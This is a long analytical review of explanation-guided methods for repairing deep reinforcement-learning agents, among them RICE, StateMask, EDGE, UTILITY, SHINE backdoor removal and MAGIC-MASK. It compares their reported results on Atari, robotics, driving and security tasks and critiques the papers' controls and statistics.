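Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE on three Atari games, two teams of StarCraft units trained with QMIX and COMA, and three contests between simulated bodies. "Direct" means continued PPO training in the environment with the trigger, without any explanation. The Atari figures are average scores and the others are win rates in per cent.

| Task | Trigger: before | Trigger: direct | Trigger: SHINE | Clean: before | Clean: direct | Clean: SHINE |
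|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.010 | 0.032 | 0.728 | 0.680 | 0.286 | 0.734 |
| Breakout | 16.40 | 20.37 | 28.63 | 22.33 | 21.82 | 25.35 |
| Space Invaders | 108.3 | 639.0 | 832.9 | 685.3 | 723.2 | 835.1 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 19.6 | 82.6 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 62.0 | 88.9 | 92.3 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 17.9 | 27.8 | 48.2 | 49.8 | 38.4 | 49.5 |
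| Sumo-Humans | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 29.3 | 23.5 | 33.5 |
| Run-To-Go-Ants | 16.2 | 37.6 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 52.9 |

With the trigger present, SHINE performed best in all eight tasks, and it kept or improved the agent's clean performance in almost all of them. Direct retraining achieved between 6 per cent (Pong) and 89 per cent (the COMA team) of SHINE's gain. It also reduced clean performance in Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Sumo-Humans.

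Some of the improvement does not come from removing the backdoor. When Yuan and colleagues applied SHINE to a Breakout agent without a backdoor, its score in the environment with the trigger rose from 19.50 to 24.99. In most other tests, SHINE hardly changed the performance of agents without backdoors, so a developer can apply it without first proving that an agent has one.

A more informative test removed the first stage, the step-level explanation. In Pong, Yuan and colleagues learned the feature mask from all the recorded states instead of only the critical ones, then retrained the agent as usual. With the trigger present, the agent scored 0.109, compared with 0.728 for the full method. Without the trigger, it scored −0.023, compared with 0.734 for the full method and 0.680 before any repair. In this test, the repair worked only with the step-level explanation. But they tested only one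 game and didn't try learning the mask from the same number of randomly chosen steps.

SHINE can work with few failures. With 20 lost and 180 won games of Pong, it scored 0.698 with the trigger and 0.709 without it. But it needs clean states. When the trigger appeared in every state, the retrained Breakout agent's clean score fell from 25.35 to 20.38. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the clean Pong score from 0.734 to 0.333, although Yuan and colleagues say the method isn't sensitive to small changes in its settings.

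*PolicyGuard* independently tested SHINE as a detector of backdoored steps, measuring the chance that a backdoored step gets a higher score than a normal one (0.5 for random guessing). SHINE averaged 0.819 for pixel triggers and 0.796 for triggers based on opponents' moves, compared with 0.856 and 0.859 for PolicyGuard. The paper also points out that SHINE needs the whole episode before it can identify a step, so it can't stop an attack in progress. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that SHINE works only after a backdoor has caused damage. It also assumes a single backdoor and, for pixel triggers, a fixed shape and position.

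Retraining requires access to the agent's network, which the buyer of a closed model may not have. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the policy unchanged. It uses a simulator to search for opponents' moves that make the agent fail, then plans a different response when those moves appear in play. This raised the win rate in humanoid contests from 35 to 53 per cent.

### Sharing critical states between agents

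For the QMIX team, SHINE explained each agent separately and combined the triggers it found. In *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), agents exchange explanations while they learn. Each agent has its own policy and its own mask network, as in StateMask, but both networks start untrained, so the method trains new agents rather than repairing existing ones.

One round of training has four steps:

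1. Each agent plays in its own copy of the environment. Its mask network gives every state a number m between 0 and 1. If m is above a threshold τ of 0.5, the agent follows its policy. Otherwise, it acts at random. Some further random actions, which become rarer as training continues, encourage exploration.
2. PPO updates each agent's policy.
3. Each mask network learns from a loss equal to the squared difference between its average output and τ, plus terms meant to preserve the reward and limit the change in behaviour.
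4. The agents share a list of states, which they use to decide where to try random actions next. The list isn't an input to any network.

The main term in step 3 can't identify critical states. A mask that outputs 0.9 in the critical half of the states and 0.1 in the rest has an average of 0.5 and a loss of zero. So does a mask with these outputs reversed, which would randomise the actions that matter. Identifying critical states therefore depends on the additional terms, which Maliha and Hougen don't define precisely. Their algorithm includes a Kullback–Leibler term, but they write in their appendix that they used this divergence only as a measurement.

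The main text and the appendix also give opposite accounts of which states the agents share. In the main text and the algorithm, agents share states where m is at or below τ, meaning those where the agent acted at random. In the appendix, they share states where the average mask value is above τ, broadcasting them every 50 steps. In both versions, the other agents avoid repeating random actions in states their peers have covered. This saves them from retesting unimportant states in the first version, but keeps them from disrupting important ones in the second.

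The table gives the final average reward after 10 million training steps, including results for two versions of MAGIC-MASK, each missing one component. In the driving task, cars have to change lanes and avoid collisions.

| Task | StateMask | Without sharing | Without adaptive exploration | Full MAGIC-MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 37.6 | 32.1 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Pong | 19.8 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
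| DouDizhu | 11 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14 |
| Driving | 13 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 15 |

Sharing helped in every task, although adaptive exploration helped slightly more. Maliha and Hougen also report that MAGIC-MASK learned faster, reaching its target in Pong after about 1.3 million steps instead of 1.5 million, and in driving after 1.6 million instead of 2.0 million. Maliha and Hougen didn't test agents that share randomly chosen states, so the benefit may come from coordinating exploration rather than from knowing which states are critical.

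The lead over StateMask is also fragile. MAGIC-MASK's reward in Connect 4 is 40.2 with τ at 0.5, but it falls to 31.7 at 0.4 and 32.8 at 0.6, well below StateMask's 37.6. StateMask explains agents that are already trained, so it isn't clear how it was used to train one from scratch.

Several of the reported numbers need an explanation that the paper doesn't give. A standard game of Atari Pong ends when one player has 21 points, so an average reward of 22.5 is impossible unless the scoring was changed. Each of the four comparison methods has exactly the same divergence score in all four tasks, which would be very unlikely in separate experiments. Maliha and Hougen also write that MAGIC-MASK's reward falls least when they disturb its critical states, but their results show that it falls most, which they explain in the same section is the better result in this test.

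They also tested the method on a football task with three attackers, a defender and a goalkeeper. Disturbing the critical states lowered the reward by 3.25, compared with 2.00 for a method that estimates each agent's importance. This is some evidence that the explanation identifies important states, but little evidence that sharing it made the team play better. The largest team had four agents, and messages between them arrived without delay or loss. Until someone reproduces the results, they are weak evidence that exchanging explanations improves a team.

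### Giving an explanation to an untrained agent

In MAGIC-MASK, all the agents learn at the same time. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) instead pass an explanation from a trained agent to an untrained one.

Their first agent has a neural network and a small memory of individual states, which favours states whose value the network predicts badly. To judge a new state, the agent takes a weighted average of the network's estimate and the value of the nearest stored state. The weight on the stored value, β, is higher the closer the two states are. After training, the agent plays one more episode, and the explanation is a list of the memories it used with β above 0.5. Each memory appears once, with a value and the action the agent took when that memory's β was highest.

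A new agent consults the list as it learns. If its current state is close enough to one on the list, it takes the listed action and adopts the listed value. This resembles EDGE's look-up table, but the actions come from a successful agent rather than from a random search. The new agent therefore learns which moments are important and what to do at them.

Blakeman and Mareschal first tested this on two small grids, where an agent must reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. They trained 12 agents for 1,000 episodes and gave the best one's explanation to 12 new agents, which solved both grids in about 250 episodes. Explanations taken from earlier in the best agent's training also sped up learning at first but usually led to worse final performance.

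One experiment tested whether the choice of memories mattered by giving other agents a random selection of the memories from the best agent's final episode, equal in length to the real explanation. On the grids, these agents did only slightly worse than those given the real explanation and still learned much faster than agents given no memories. Most of the benefit there came from receiving some of a good agent's experience, and little came from picking the right moments.

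The choice mattered much more in the continuous version of Mountain Car, where RICE had failed to help a stuck agent. Blakeman and Mareschal trained 50 agents in each group. Agents with the real explanation learned faster and earned more reward on average than those without one, and did substantially better than those with random memories. Blakeman and Mareschal suggest that a few random memories cover too little of a continuous state space. The beginners here could draw on an agent that had already learned to build up speed, unlike the stuck agent in the RICE experiment.

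Blakeman and Mareschal acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from copying the best of 50 agents. The best agent with an explanation did about as well as the best without one, so they conclude that an explanation makes a learner more likely to find a policy that another agent has already learned, not to discover a better one. The listed actions also stay fixed during training. This may explain why the new agents' performance was more stable, but it means a learner can't correct a mistake inherited from its teacher.

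## The design the methods share and the choices that separate them

Blakeman and Mareschal gave their explanation to a beginner. In the five refinement methods, the explanation goes back to the agent it describes. EDGE, AIRS, StateMask and RICE all do this in roughly the same way:

1. Run the target agent and record its episodes.
2. Score each step by its effect on the return.
3. Select the step, or the stretch of steps, with the highest scores.
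4. Try other behaviour from there, and keep what raises the return.
5. Test the changed agent over complete episodes from the normal starting states.

The parts are fairly interchangeable. Cheng and colleagues ran StateMask's retraining on EDGE's scores and, in the RICE paper, ran RICE's refinement on scores from AIRS and from integrated gradients, a saliency method that EDGE was compared against. A developer with a better way of scoring steps could so keep the rest of the procedure.

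Liu and Zhu depart from this template at steps 2 to 4. UTILITY scores a state together with the action the agent took there, comparing that action with the best alternative. It then discourages the worst choices, and it starts every training episode normally instead of from the states where those choices occurred. It also changes the reward throughout the task, so its repair is less local than those of the other four methods.

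### The five methods side by side

| | EDGE | AIRS | StateMask | RICE | UTILITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the explanation | Recorded episodes | Recorded episodes | Live play with random actions | Live play with random actions | Recorded episodes, plus live play to estimate action-values |
| Access needed to explain the agent | States, actions, final result | States, total reward | States, and the agent's action in each | States, and the agent's action in each | States, actions, true reward function |
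| What the repair changes | Look-up table | Retraining data or start states (driving); actions in two states (mining) | Start states | Start states and reward | Reward and constraints |
| Do network weights change? | No | Driving yes, mining no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exploration | Random actions at five steps | Random alternatives (mining); unspecified (driving) | PPO's own randomness | PPO's randomness and a novelty bonus | Entropy bonus |
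| Guarantee for the repaired agent | None | None | None (the proof covers the mask) | Upper limit on the sub-optimality gap | Best possible return in the limit, for finite tasks |

In practice, the other rows matter more than the last one for choosing a method, because both guarantees in the last row depend on conditions that the experiments don't meet.

Retraining an agent requires more access than the papers suggest. The access that Cheng and colleagues assume in StateMask is enough to explain the agent but not to retrain it, because retraining changes the network's weights. The buyer of a closed agent could therefore find its critical states and still be unable to repair it. EDGE's table avoids this problem by overriding the agent from outside. Another solution is to copy the agent, as Cheng and colleagues did with the Hopper agent trained by SAC. Copying should also work for a closed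 agent that answers enough queries, though the copy may be poor in states that the original rarely visits.

The choice between recordings and live play is partly about safety. RICE trained its mask network for 300,000 steps on each robot task, about 2.4 million in driving and 10 million in network defence, mixing in random actions throughout. Random actions do little harm in a simulator but could be disastrous on a working computer network. A developer can collect recordings without that risk, but they don't show the effects of actions the agent never takes.

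A developer has to check more of the agent after a repair that changes the network's weights than after one that doesn't. A look-up table changes the policy only where it has an entry, and anyone can read or delete the entries. Retraining can change the agent's whole strategy. In RICE's case study on malware, the agent makes at most ten alterations to a file to get it past a detector. Before refinement, at least 98 per cent of its alterations over 500 runs added bytes to unused space. After retraining from critical states only, at least 94 per cent changed the timestamp. The agent's success rate from the normal start barely changed, so a developer could not have detected the new behaviour from that figure alone.

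### One bad lane change, five repairs

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not an experiment. The situation resembles the driving crash in the RICE paper.

Suppose a drive consists of three decisions and has a return of 1 if the car arrives and 0 if it crashes. At decision 1 the road is clear, and nothing the agent does affects the result. At decision 2 another car is coming up in the next lane. The agent can change lane, stay in its lane or brake hard, and it always changes lane. In 40 per cent of drives the other car is fast, but the agent can't see this until decision 3, when a crash is already unavoidable. If the other car is slow, the agent arrives whatever it does at decision 3.

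Changing lane at decision 2 is therefore worth 0.6. Staying in the lane is worth 0.9 whatever the other car's speed. Braking hard is worth 0 because the car behind hits the agent.

**EDGE** looks for steps that predict the result. All the recordings are alike up to decision 2, so nothing there separates the crashes from the arrivals. The state at decision 3 predicts the result perfectly, so decision 3 should get the largest weight. EDGE then replays a crash up to that point and tries ten random actions. All ten fail, so its table stays empty.

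Real drives have many more steps, and EDGE's five-step window might reach back to decision 2. In that case, a random attempt would rescue the drive with probability 0.3, and ten attempts would include at least one success 97 per cent of the time. The table would then contain the right action, but the table wouldn't help in slightly different traffic.

AIRS can recognise the fast car whenever it appears, because its scores depend on the state, not the step number. But it also learns from recordings, so it should select decision 3 as well. If training restarts there, every action leads to the same result, so every advantage is zero and PPO has nothing to learn from. AIRS and EDGE would both have a better chance if the agent had sometimes stayed in its lane, because the recordings would then show that this ended better.

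**StateMask** tests each decision by changing the action. Replacing the lane change at decision 2 with one of the other two actions lowers the average return from 0.6 to 0.45, while random actions at decisions 1 and 3 have no effect. StateMask therefore selects decision 2 and retrains the agent from there. During retraining, the agent tries staying in the lane, which has an advantage of 0.3 over the old policy, so PPO makes that action more likely. The agent does not practice decision 1, which is harmless here but might not be in a longer drive.

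**RICE** also selects decision 2. If its random action can be any of the three, the average return falls to 0.5. With p = 0.25, a quarter of the training drives start at decision 2. The rest start normally but soon reach the same decision, so resetting saves very little time. It would save much more if the dangerous junction came after ten minutes of easy road.

RICE's selection also depends on braking being a bad idea. If braking were worth 0.7, RICE would overlook the decision, though StateMask would not.

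**UTILITY** subtracts 0.6 from 0.9 and lists the lane change as a misleading action with a level of 0.3. The value of braking doesn't matter if it is below 0.9. The refined agent then incurs a cost for changing lane at decision 2, and the shaped reward may further discourage the lane change. The cost must also apply in similar situations, but if it applies to every lane change near another car, the agent may stay in its lane and miss its exit.

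In this example, restarting a little before decision 2 might be even better, because the agent could learn to arrive there more slowly. RICE resets to the highest-scoring state, and StateMask resets to the start of the highest-scoring stretch, so how far back to restart is still an open design choice.

### Returning to the middle of an episode

EDGE, StateMask and RICE all have to return the agent to the middle of an episode, and so does AIRS if the later description of its retraining is right. EDGE and StateMask restart the episode and repeat the recorded actions. RICE restores a saved copy of the simulator, using a reset function similar to the one in Go-Explore, an exploration method that Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019.

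Repeating the actions works only if the environment responds the same way each time. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going differently, such as another driver braking, the replay reaches the intended state 37 per cent of the time after 100 steps, but only 2 per cent after 400. Fixing the simulator's random seed solves this if the simulator allows it.

A saved copy restores the state exactly, even if the earlier steps were random. What happens next can still vary, which helps the agent learn a response that works in more than one version of events. But the copy must include everything that affects the future, such as where the other drivers intend to go and, if the policy is a recurrent network, the agent's memory. Guo and colleagues handled a similar problem in their fidelity test. They kept feeding observations to recurrent policies while random actions replaced the agent's own,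 so that there would be no gap in the agent's memory.

A physical robot cannot be reset to a saved state, so it would need the goal-based training that Cheng and colleagues suggest. They would make the critical state in the recorded trajectory the final goal and choose some earlier states as intermediate goals. The agent would receive the next goal as part of its input and earn a reward for reaching each goal. If the critical state were at step 400, for example, the intermediate goals could be the states at steps 100, 200 and 300.

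This untested approach would have drawbacks. If the agent reaches each of the four goals 95 per cent of the time, it reaches all four in 81 per cent of attempts. Someone also has to decide how close to a goal counts as reaching it, a problem that also limits EDGE's table. And for a car, the critical state may occur just before a collision, so returning to it repeatedly on a real road would be dangerous.

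A simpler option would borrow from Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, one of the methods RICE was compared with, in which the old policy plays the first part of an episode and a new policy takes over. A mask network can score a state without seeing the rest of the episode, so the old policy could act until the score passed some threshold, and the policy in training could then take over. This would not require resetting the environment to a chosen state, but every attempt would include all the steps before the switch, and the policy in training would still rarely encounter rare situations.

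UTILITY can refine a policy without resets, but its explanation is harder to produce without them because the method estimates an action-value by averaging many runs from the same state and action. Liu and Zhu describe the need to interact with the environment as a limitation and hope to extend the method to learning from a fixed set of recordings.

Dependence on simulators is a more serious problem in some applications than in others. Cheng and colleagues argue that most of today's applications rely on a simulator for training anyway, and that developers of self-driving cars test their agents in simulation before using real roads. Their survey, however, lists autonomous driving, healthcare and industrial control as areas where interaction may be too expensive, risky or impractical, so that agents have to learn from existing data. A repair that works in a simulator may also fail outside it.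 Refinement favours whatever earns more reward in simulation, which could include cutting in front of simulated drivers who always brake in time.

### What people still supply

Cheng and colleagues call RICE "an automatic process" that "saves manual effort". This is fair for marking mistakes, but people still define what counts as a mistake when they write the reward function. In the network-defence task, for instance, the defender loses points while an attacker has administrator access to a machine, and loses one point each time it restores a machine to a clean state, because this interrupts the service. A refined defender that scores higher is better only if those penalties reflect how much break-ins and interruptions actually harm the network's owner.

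None of the five methods corrects a wrong reward function. UTILITY comes closest to examining the reward, since it infers what the agent seems to be maximising, but it treats the official reward as correct. This limitation matters in cases like RICE's malware task, where the agent's reward after each alteration was the detector's original score for the file minus its current score. If the first alteration lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.7 and repeating it twice had no further effect, the agent would still earn 0.2 for each of the three steps, or 0.6 in total. The mask network's scores gave a clue to the fault, but the researchers had to identify it and rewrite the reward to depend only on the current and next states. They also chose to multiply the intermediate rewards by three.

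People also choose the settings. RICE considers five values of p and four of λ, counting zero, so a developer who tried every combination would have to refine the agent 20 times. For UTILITY, developers must set the number of misleading pairs, the cost of each pair, a budget, and the length of each loop. For EDGE, they must set the number of attempts per lost game. Developers can automate the search for good settings, but they still have to choose what to compare them on.

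Finally, someone has to decide whether to use the new agent. A higher average return may not settle this, because an agent can improve on average while getting worse in a rare but important situation. Tests can also easily miss rare failures. Yu and colleagues' refined driving agent succeeded in all 500 of its test drives, but an agent that fails on average once in every 170 drives would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Whether such a failure rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure, and this is much harder to decide for a real car than for a simulated one.

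## How much of the improvement comes from the explanation

A refined agent can improve for reasons unrelated to the explanation. It has trained for longer and practised from new starting points, and with RICE it has also received a novelty bonus. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers need a second run that keeps all of this and changes only which states the agent restarts from.

Cheng and colleagues included a random-explanation control in the RICE paper. The original agent plays an episode as usual, but the simulator then returns to a randomly chosen state from that episode instead of the state the mask network scores highest.

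### Random states in place of critical ones

In selfish mining, the agent scored 14.36 before refinement, 16.56 after RICE and 15.09 after refinement from random states. RICE therefore raised the score by 2.20. Refinement from random states left the score 1.47 lower than RICE did, a shortfall equal to 67 per cent of RICE's gain.

The table shows this calculation for all eight tasks. The RICE paper doesn't report the shares, but they can be calculated from its scores. The numbers in brackets are the standard deviations of the refined agent's scores.

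| Task | Gain, random states | Gain, critical states | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +89.54 (39.06) | +104.47 (20.98) | 14% |
| Walker2d | +200.85 (6.38) | +214.00 (3.15) | 6% |
| Reacher | +2.68 (0.42) | +3.13 (0.03) | 14% |
| HalfCheetah | +107.92 (0.76) | +114.80 (3.22) | 6% |
| Selfish mining | +0.73 (0.28) | +2.20 (0.63) | 67% |
| Network defence | −2.30 (2.34) | +3.62 (0.32) | more than all |
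| Driving | +1.42 (1.77) | +6.73 (1.65) | 79% |
| Malware | +6.40 (7.60) | +15.33 (8.71) | 58% |

In the robot tasks, random states worked almost as well as critical ones. Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah repeat nearly the same stride throughout an episode, so it probably matters little which states the agent practises from. In the other four tasks, most of the gain disappeared when random states were used. The results of Blakeman and Mareschal's experiments with random memories also depended on the task, with little difference on small grids and a large difference in Mountain Car.

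In network defence, refining from random states lowered the agent's score from −23.64 to −25.94. The drop is about one standard deviation, so it could be chance. It could also be a real effect, because half of the training episodes in this task began from the selected states. If the attacker had already done its damage in many of those states, the defender would have spent much of its training in situations it could not recover from.

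The explanation looks more important when RICE is compared with continued PPO training instead of the unrefined agent. Refinement from random states kept RICE's mixed starts and novelty bonus, but it still did worse than continued PPO in five of the eight tasks. It did better only in Hopper, Walker2d and selfish mining. In Hopper, RICE finished 25.16 points ahead of continued PPO, and it loses 14.93 of those points, or 59 per cent, when random states replace the ones the explanation picks. The loss is 77 per cent in Walker2d and 90 per cent in selfish mining. So in the robot tasks, the explanation accounts for a small part of the total gain but most of RICE's advantage over training for longer.

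### How certain the differences are

Cheng and colleagues write that refinement with their explanation "significantly outperforms the random baseline", but they don't report a significance test or how many runs each score is based on. They mention three repetitions for their fidelity test, so three is a reasonable guess for these scores too.

With three runs for each kind of state, RICE's lead over random states would be 0.6 times its standard error in Hopper, 1.3 times in malware and 1.9 times in Reacher. In the other five tasks, it would be between 3.2 and 4.3 times. The evidence is therefore fairly good for selfish mining, network defence and driving, where the leads are also large. The malware result is much less certain, although using random states lost over half of the gain there. If the true differences are as large as the reported ones, researchers would need about 14 runs with each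 kind of state in malware, and about 70 in Hopper, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

The comparison also leaves out the time RICE spends training its mask network, about 18 hours in network defence and 11 in malware. Random states don't need this network. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether they gave the random version the same time for extra refinement. A developer with limited training time would want to know whether it would then catch up.

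Alternatively, the mask network may help mainly by choosing the right part of the episode. If the best place to restart is usually around step 20 of 100, before the agent has committed to a course of action, a random state would often be too late, because it comes at step 50 on average. Always restarting at step 20 might then work as well as using the mask network. Researchers could test this by shuffling the mask network's chosen step numbers between episodes. If the shuffled version did as well as RICE, the benefit would come from the timing rather than from recognising particular states.

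### Different explanations in the same repair

Cheng and colleagues also ran RICE's refinement on the four robots with states chosen by other explanation methods. The table shows how much better each method did than random selection.

| Task | Integrated gradients | AIRS | StateMask | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +4.26 | +5.51 | +12.88 | +14.93 |
| Walker2d | +2.51 | +6.71 | +13.03 | +13.15 |
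| Reacher | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.42 | +0.45 |
| HalfCheetah | +0.80 | +1.97 | +4.22 | +6.88 |

RICE did best in all four tasks, followed by AIRS, integrated gradients and random states. AIRS achieved 29 to 51 per cent of RICE's advantage over random states, and integrated gradients 12 to 29 per cent. However, these are the four tasks where the choice of states mattered least. A comparison in mining, driving and malware, the kinds of task on which Yu and colleagues had tested AIRS, would have been more informative.

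Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask's mask network with RICE's in all eight tasks, and StateMask's achieved at least 89 per cent of RICE's gain in each. The largest relative gap was in driving, where the agent scored 16.28 with StateMask's states and 17.03 with RICE's. RICE's simpler way of training the mask therefore saves time but makes little difference to how much the agent improves.

Even so, RICE's mask did slightly better in all eight tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the two masks were equally good. RICE's mask may be a little better, although Cheng and colleagues present the two as equivalent. The experiments may also have favoured it slightly, for instance if they chose p and λ by trying values with RICE's mask. That would also have favoured it over random states, which did worse in all eight tasks. This bias could explain some of the small gaps on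 the robots, but hardly the large ones in mining, network defence and driving.

### Does higher fidelity lead to a better repair?

If an explanation's fidelity predicted how well it guides repairs, developers could compare explanations by replaying episodes with random actions, without retraining an agent for each one. The results in the RICE paper are consistent with such a link. The two mask networks have similar fidelity and lead to similar repairs, while random states have lower fidelity and lead to worse repairs. But Cheng and colleagues give no fidelity scores for AIRS or integrated gradients, so we can't check whether the methods in between follow the same order.

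Cheng and colleagues' StateMask experiments provide a broader check because they used four explanation methods to repair well-trained agents in seven games. In place of fidelity scores, we can use their attack test, which forces the agent to act randomly at the 10 per cent of steps each method ranks highest. The steps StateMask ranked highest led to the most damaging attack and the best repair in all seven games.

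This could be specific to StateMask. Comparing the other three methods in pairs on each of the seven games gives 21 comparisons. In 16 of them, the method with the more damaging attack also led to the better repair, whereas chance alone would give 10 or 11. Some of the differences are tiny, but this suggests that fidelity is a useful guide.

However, an explanation's results in fidelity and attack tests don't reliably predict how much it will improve the agent. In Kick-And-Defend, attacks on the steps EDGE picked did the least damage, lowering the win rate by 10 points compared with 28 for LazyMDP, yet EDGE's repair was second only to StateMask's. The type of repair matters too. With the look-up table in You-Shall-Not-Pass, the steps Value-max picked led to a larger gain than StateMask's. For the half-trained Breakthrough agent, all four explanations led to nearly the same improvement, although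 StateMask's had the highest fidelity.

The other test in the survey by Cheng and colleagues measures how good an explanation is by how much the refined agent improves. This makes sense for a developer who only wants a better agent, but it can't show that good explanations lead to good repairs, because an explanation counts as good only if the repair worked.

### Methods that use no explanation

Several other methods restart an agent from selected states or make better use of its experience without explaining anything. The RICE paper discusses four of them but tests only two under their own names.

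Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (JSRL) starts each episode with an old policy, switches to a new one partway through, and gradually moves the switch point. Cheng and colleagues object that this schedule may not reflect why the old policy succeeds or fails. To use JSRL for refinement, they made the new policy a copy of the old one. Because the two policies are identical at first, the switch initially affects only which steps the new policy learns from.

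JSRL did worse than both continued PPO and RICE's refinement with random states in seven of the eight tasks, all except network defence. JSRL was designed to train a new policy with help from an old one, so converting it to refine an existing policy may have removed much of its benefit.

PPO++, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the closest alternative to RICE. It starts some training episodes normally and others from states that an existing policy has visited. Cheng and colleagues regard it as a special case of RICE in which the explanation is random, so they use their random control to argue that RICE is better than PPO++. The control also includes a novelty bonus, which isn't part of PPO++ as they describe it. They didn't run PPO++ itself, and its best settings might have produced a different result.

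Go-Explore keeps an archive of states it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. RICE resets the simulator in a similar way but rewards novelty, whereas Cheng and colleagues describe exploration in methods like Go-Explore as typically random. They didn't compare the two, though the comparison would have been interesting in Mountain Car, where RICE failed because the agent had seen so little. An archive can favour the furthest or least visited states, which may be more useful to such an agent than the states where random actions do the most harm.

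Self-imitation learning trains the agent to repeat its own past successes and doesn't change where episodes start. On the four robots, it achieved between 40 and 93 per cent of RICE's gain. On Reacher, it scored −2.87, better than continued PPO (−3.04) and better than RICE's refinement with states chosen at random (−3.11), by integrated gradients (−2.99) or by AIRS (−2.89). A developer working on Reacher could therefore have achieved most of the improvement without training an explanation model.

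### When people act on the explanation

None of these alternatives would have shown the developers that the reward function was wrong, which the mask network's scores helped them see in the malware task.

The agent sometimes compressed the file with a packing tool several times in a row. Each attempt earned a similar reward, but the mask network gave only the first a high score, with the rest scored as having almost no effect on the result. Cheng and colleagues asked why redundant actions should earn the same reward as a useful one. They had also noticed that continued PPO training helped less than they expected. For both reasons, they examined the reward function.

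Cheng and colleagues found that the old reward function compared the detector's current score for the file with its score at the start of the episode, so the agent kept receiving rewards for progress it had already made. Suppose the first attempt lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7 and two more attempts change nothing. The old function gives a reward of 0.2 three times. The corrected function presumably rewards the change at each step, multiplied by three because Cheng and colleagues also scaled up the intermediate rewards. It would therefore give 0.6 for the first attempt and nothing for the others. The total is the same in this example, but the corrected function assigns all of it to the action that helped, which agrees with the mask network's scores.

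Training a new agent with the corrected reward raised the success rate from 42.2 to 72.0 per cent. This gain was almost twice what RICE achieved by refining agents under the faulty reward.

The explanation contributed to this, but it's hard to say how much. Someone who read the reward function carefully might have found the fault without it. Cheng and colleagues made both corrections at once, so their result doesn't show whether the new formula or the larger intermediate rewards helped more. They also didn't refine the new agent with RICE, which would have shown how much an explanation can still help once the reward is right.

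### Tests by other researchers

Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. Xinyu Xing co-wrote EDGE, AIRS, StateMask, RICE and the survey that recommends them. Jiahao Yu co-wrote all of these except EDGE, and Wenbo Guo, Xian Wu and Zelei Cheng each co-wrote three of the five. They have published unfavourable results about their own earlier methods, such as the damage from StateMask's fine-tuning, but they also chose most of the tasks, competing methods and settings.

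Others have built on this work without repeating its main tests. For example, Maliha and Hougen extended StateMask to teams but trained new agents instead of repairing existing ones.

In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Yan and Yang (2025) provide a more direct test. They ran the published RICE code on their own agents for Pong and three robots, as a baseline for a method called ULTRA. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes, with the standard deviation across random seeds in brackets. LIR is the method from Liu and Zhu's comparison that learns an extra reward without an explanation.

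| Task | PPO | RICE | LIR | ULTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.35 (0.20) | 0.80 (0.10) |
| Hopper | 3571.68 (85.78) | 3756.24 (69.47) | 3778.62 (55.58) | 3986.52 (71.72) |
| Walker2d | 3639.96 (98.73) | 3721.58 (55.96) | 3729.74 (54.78) | 4206.15 (84.17) |
| Ant | 5865.47 (127.26) | 5932.36 (91.81) | 5974.65 (91.37) | 6249.76 (96.33) |

RICE clearly improved the Hopper agent, by more than twice the standard deviation. Its gains in Walker2d and Ant are smaller than the variation between PPO runs, and it had no effect in Pong. These results don't show how much the explanation contributed, because the main experiments include no version with random states for comparison.

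LIR's average is slightly higher than RICE's in all four tasks, and it was higher in all eight of Liu and Zhu's. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, but all twelve are in the same direction, which suggests that a learned reward can do at least as well as RICE. Self-imitation did better than RICE in seven of Liu and Zhu's eight tasks but worse in all four of Cheng and colleagues'. The two studies used different agents and training algorithms, and researchers usually know how to get the best from their own method. Tan and colleagues tried several settings for ULTRA, but their main text mentions no similar search for RICE's p and λ.

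ULTRA also uses an explanation, but gets it from a language model, GPT-4o. A program first describes the agent's recorded episodes in words. The language model then picks the critical states, suggests better actions for them and assigns them extra rewards. During further training, the agent takes the suggested action from a look-up table whenever it reaches one of those states.

Tan and colleagues also tested parts of ULTRA separately in Hopper, using its rewards but not its suggested actions. This version scored 3890.54. The score fell to 3801.56 when StateMask, rather than the language model, chose the states, and to 3788.89 when the language model chose the states but a novelty bonus replaced its rewards. Choosing the states and choosing the rewards therefore seem about equally important, although each comparison covers only one robot and the differences are little more than one standard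 deviation.

Some of ULTRA's advantage may also come from the information people put in the language model's instructions. In Pong, these instructions define when a round ends and include a request to look for actions likely to end it early. A mask network has to learn this from the rewards.
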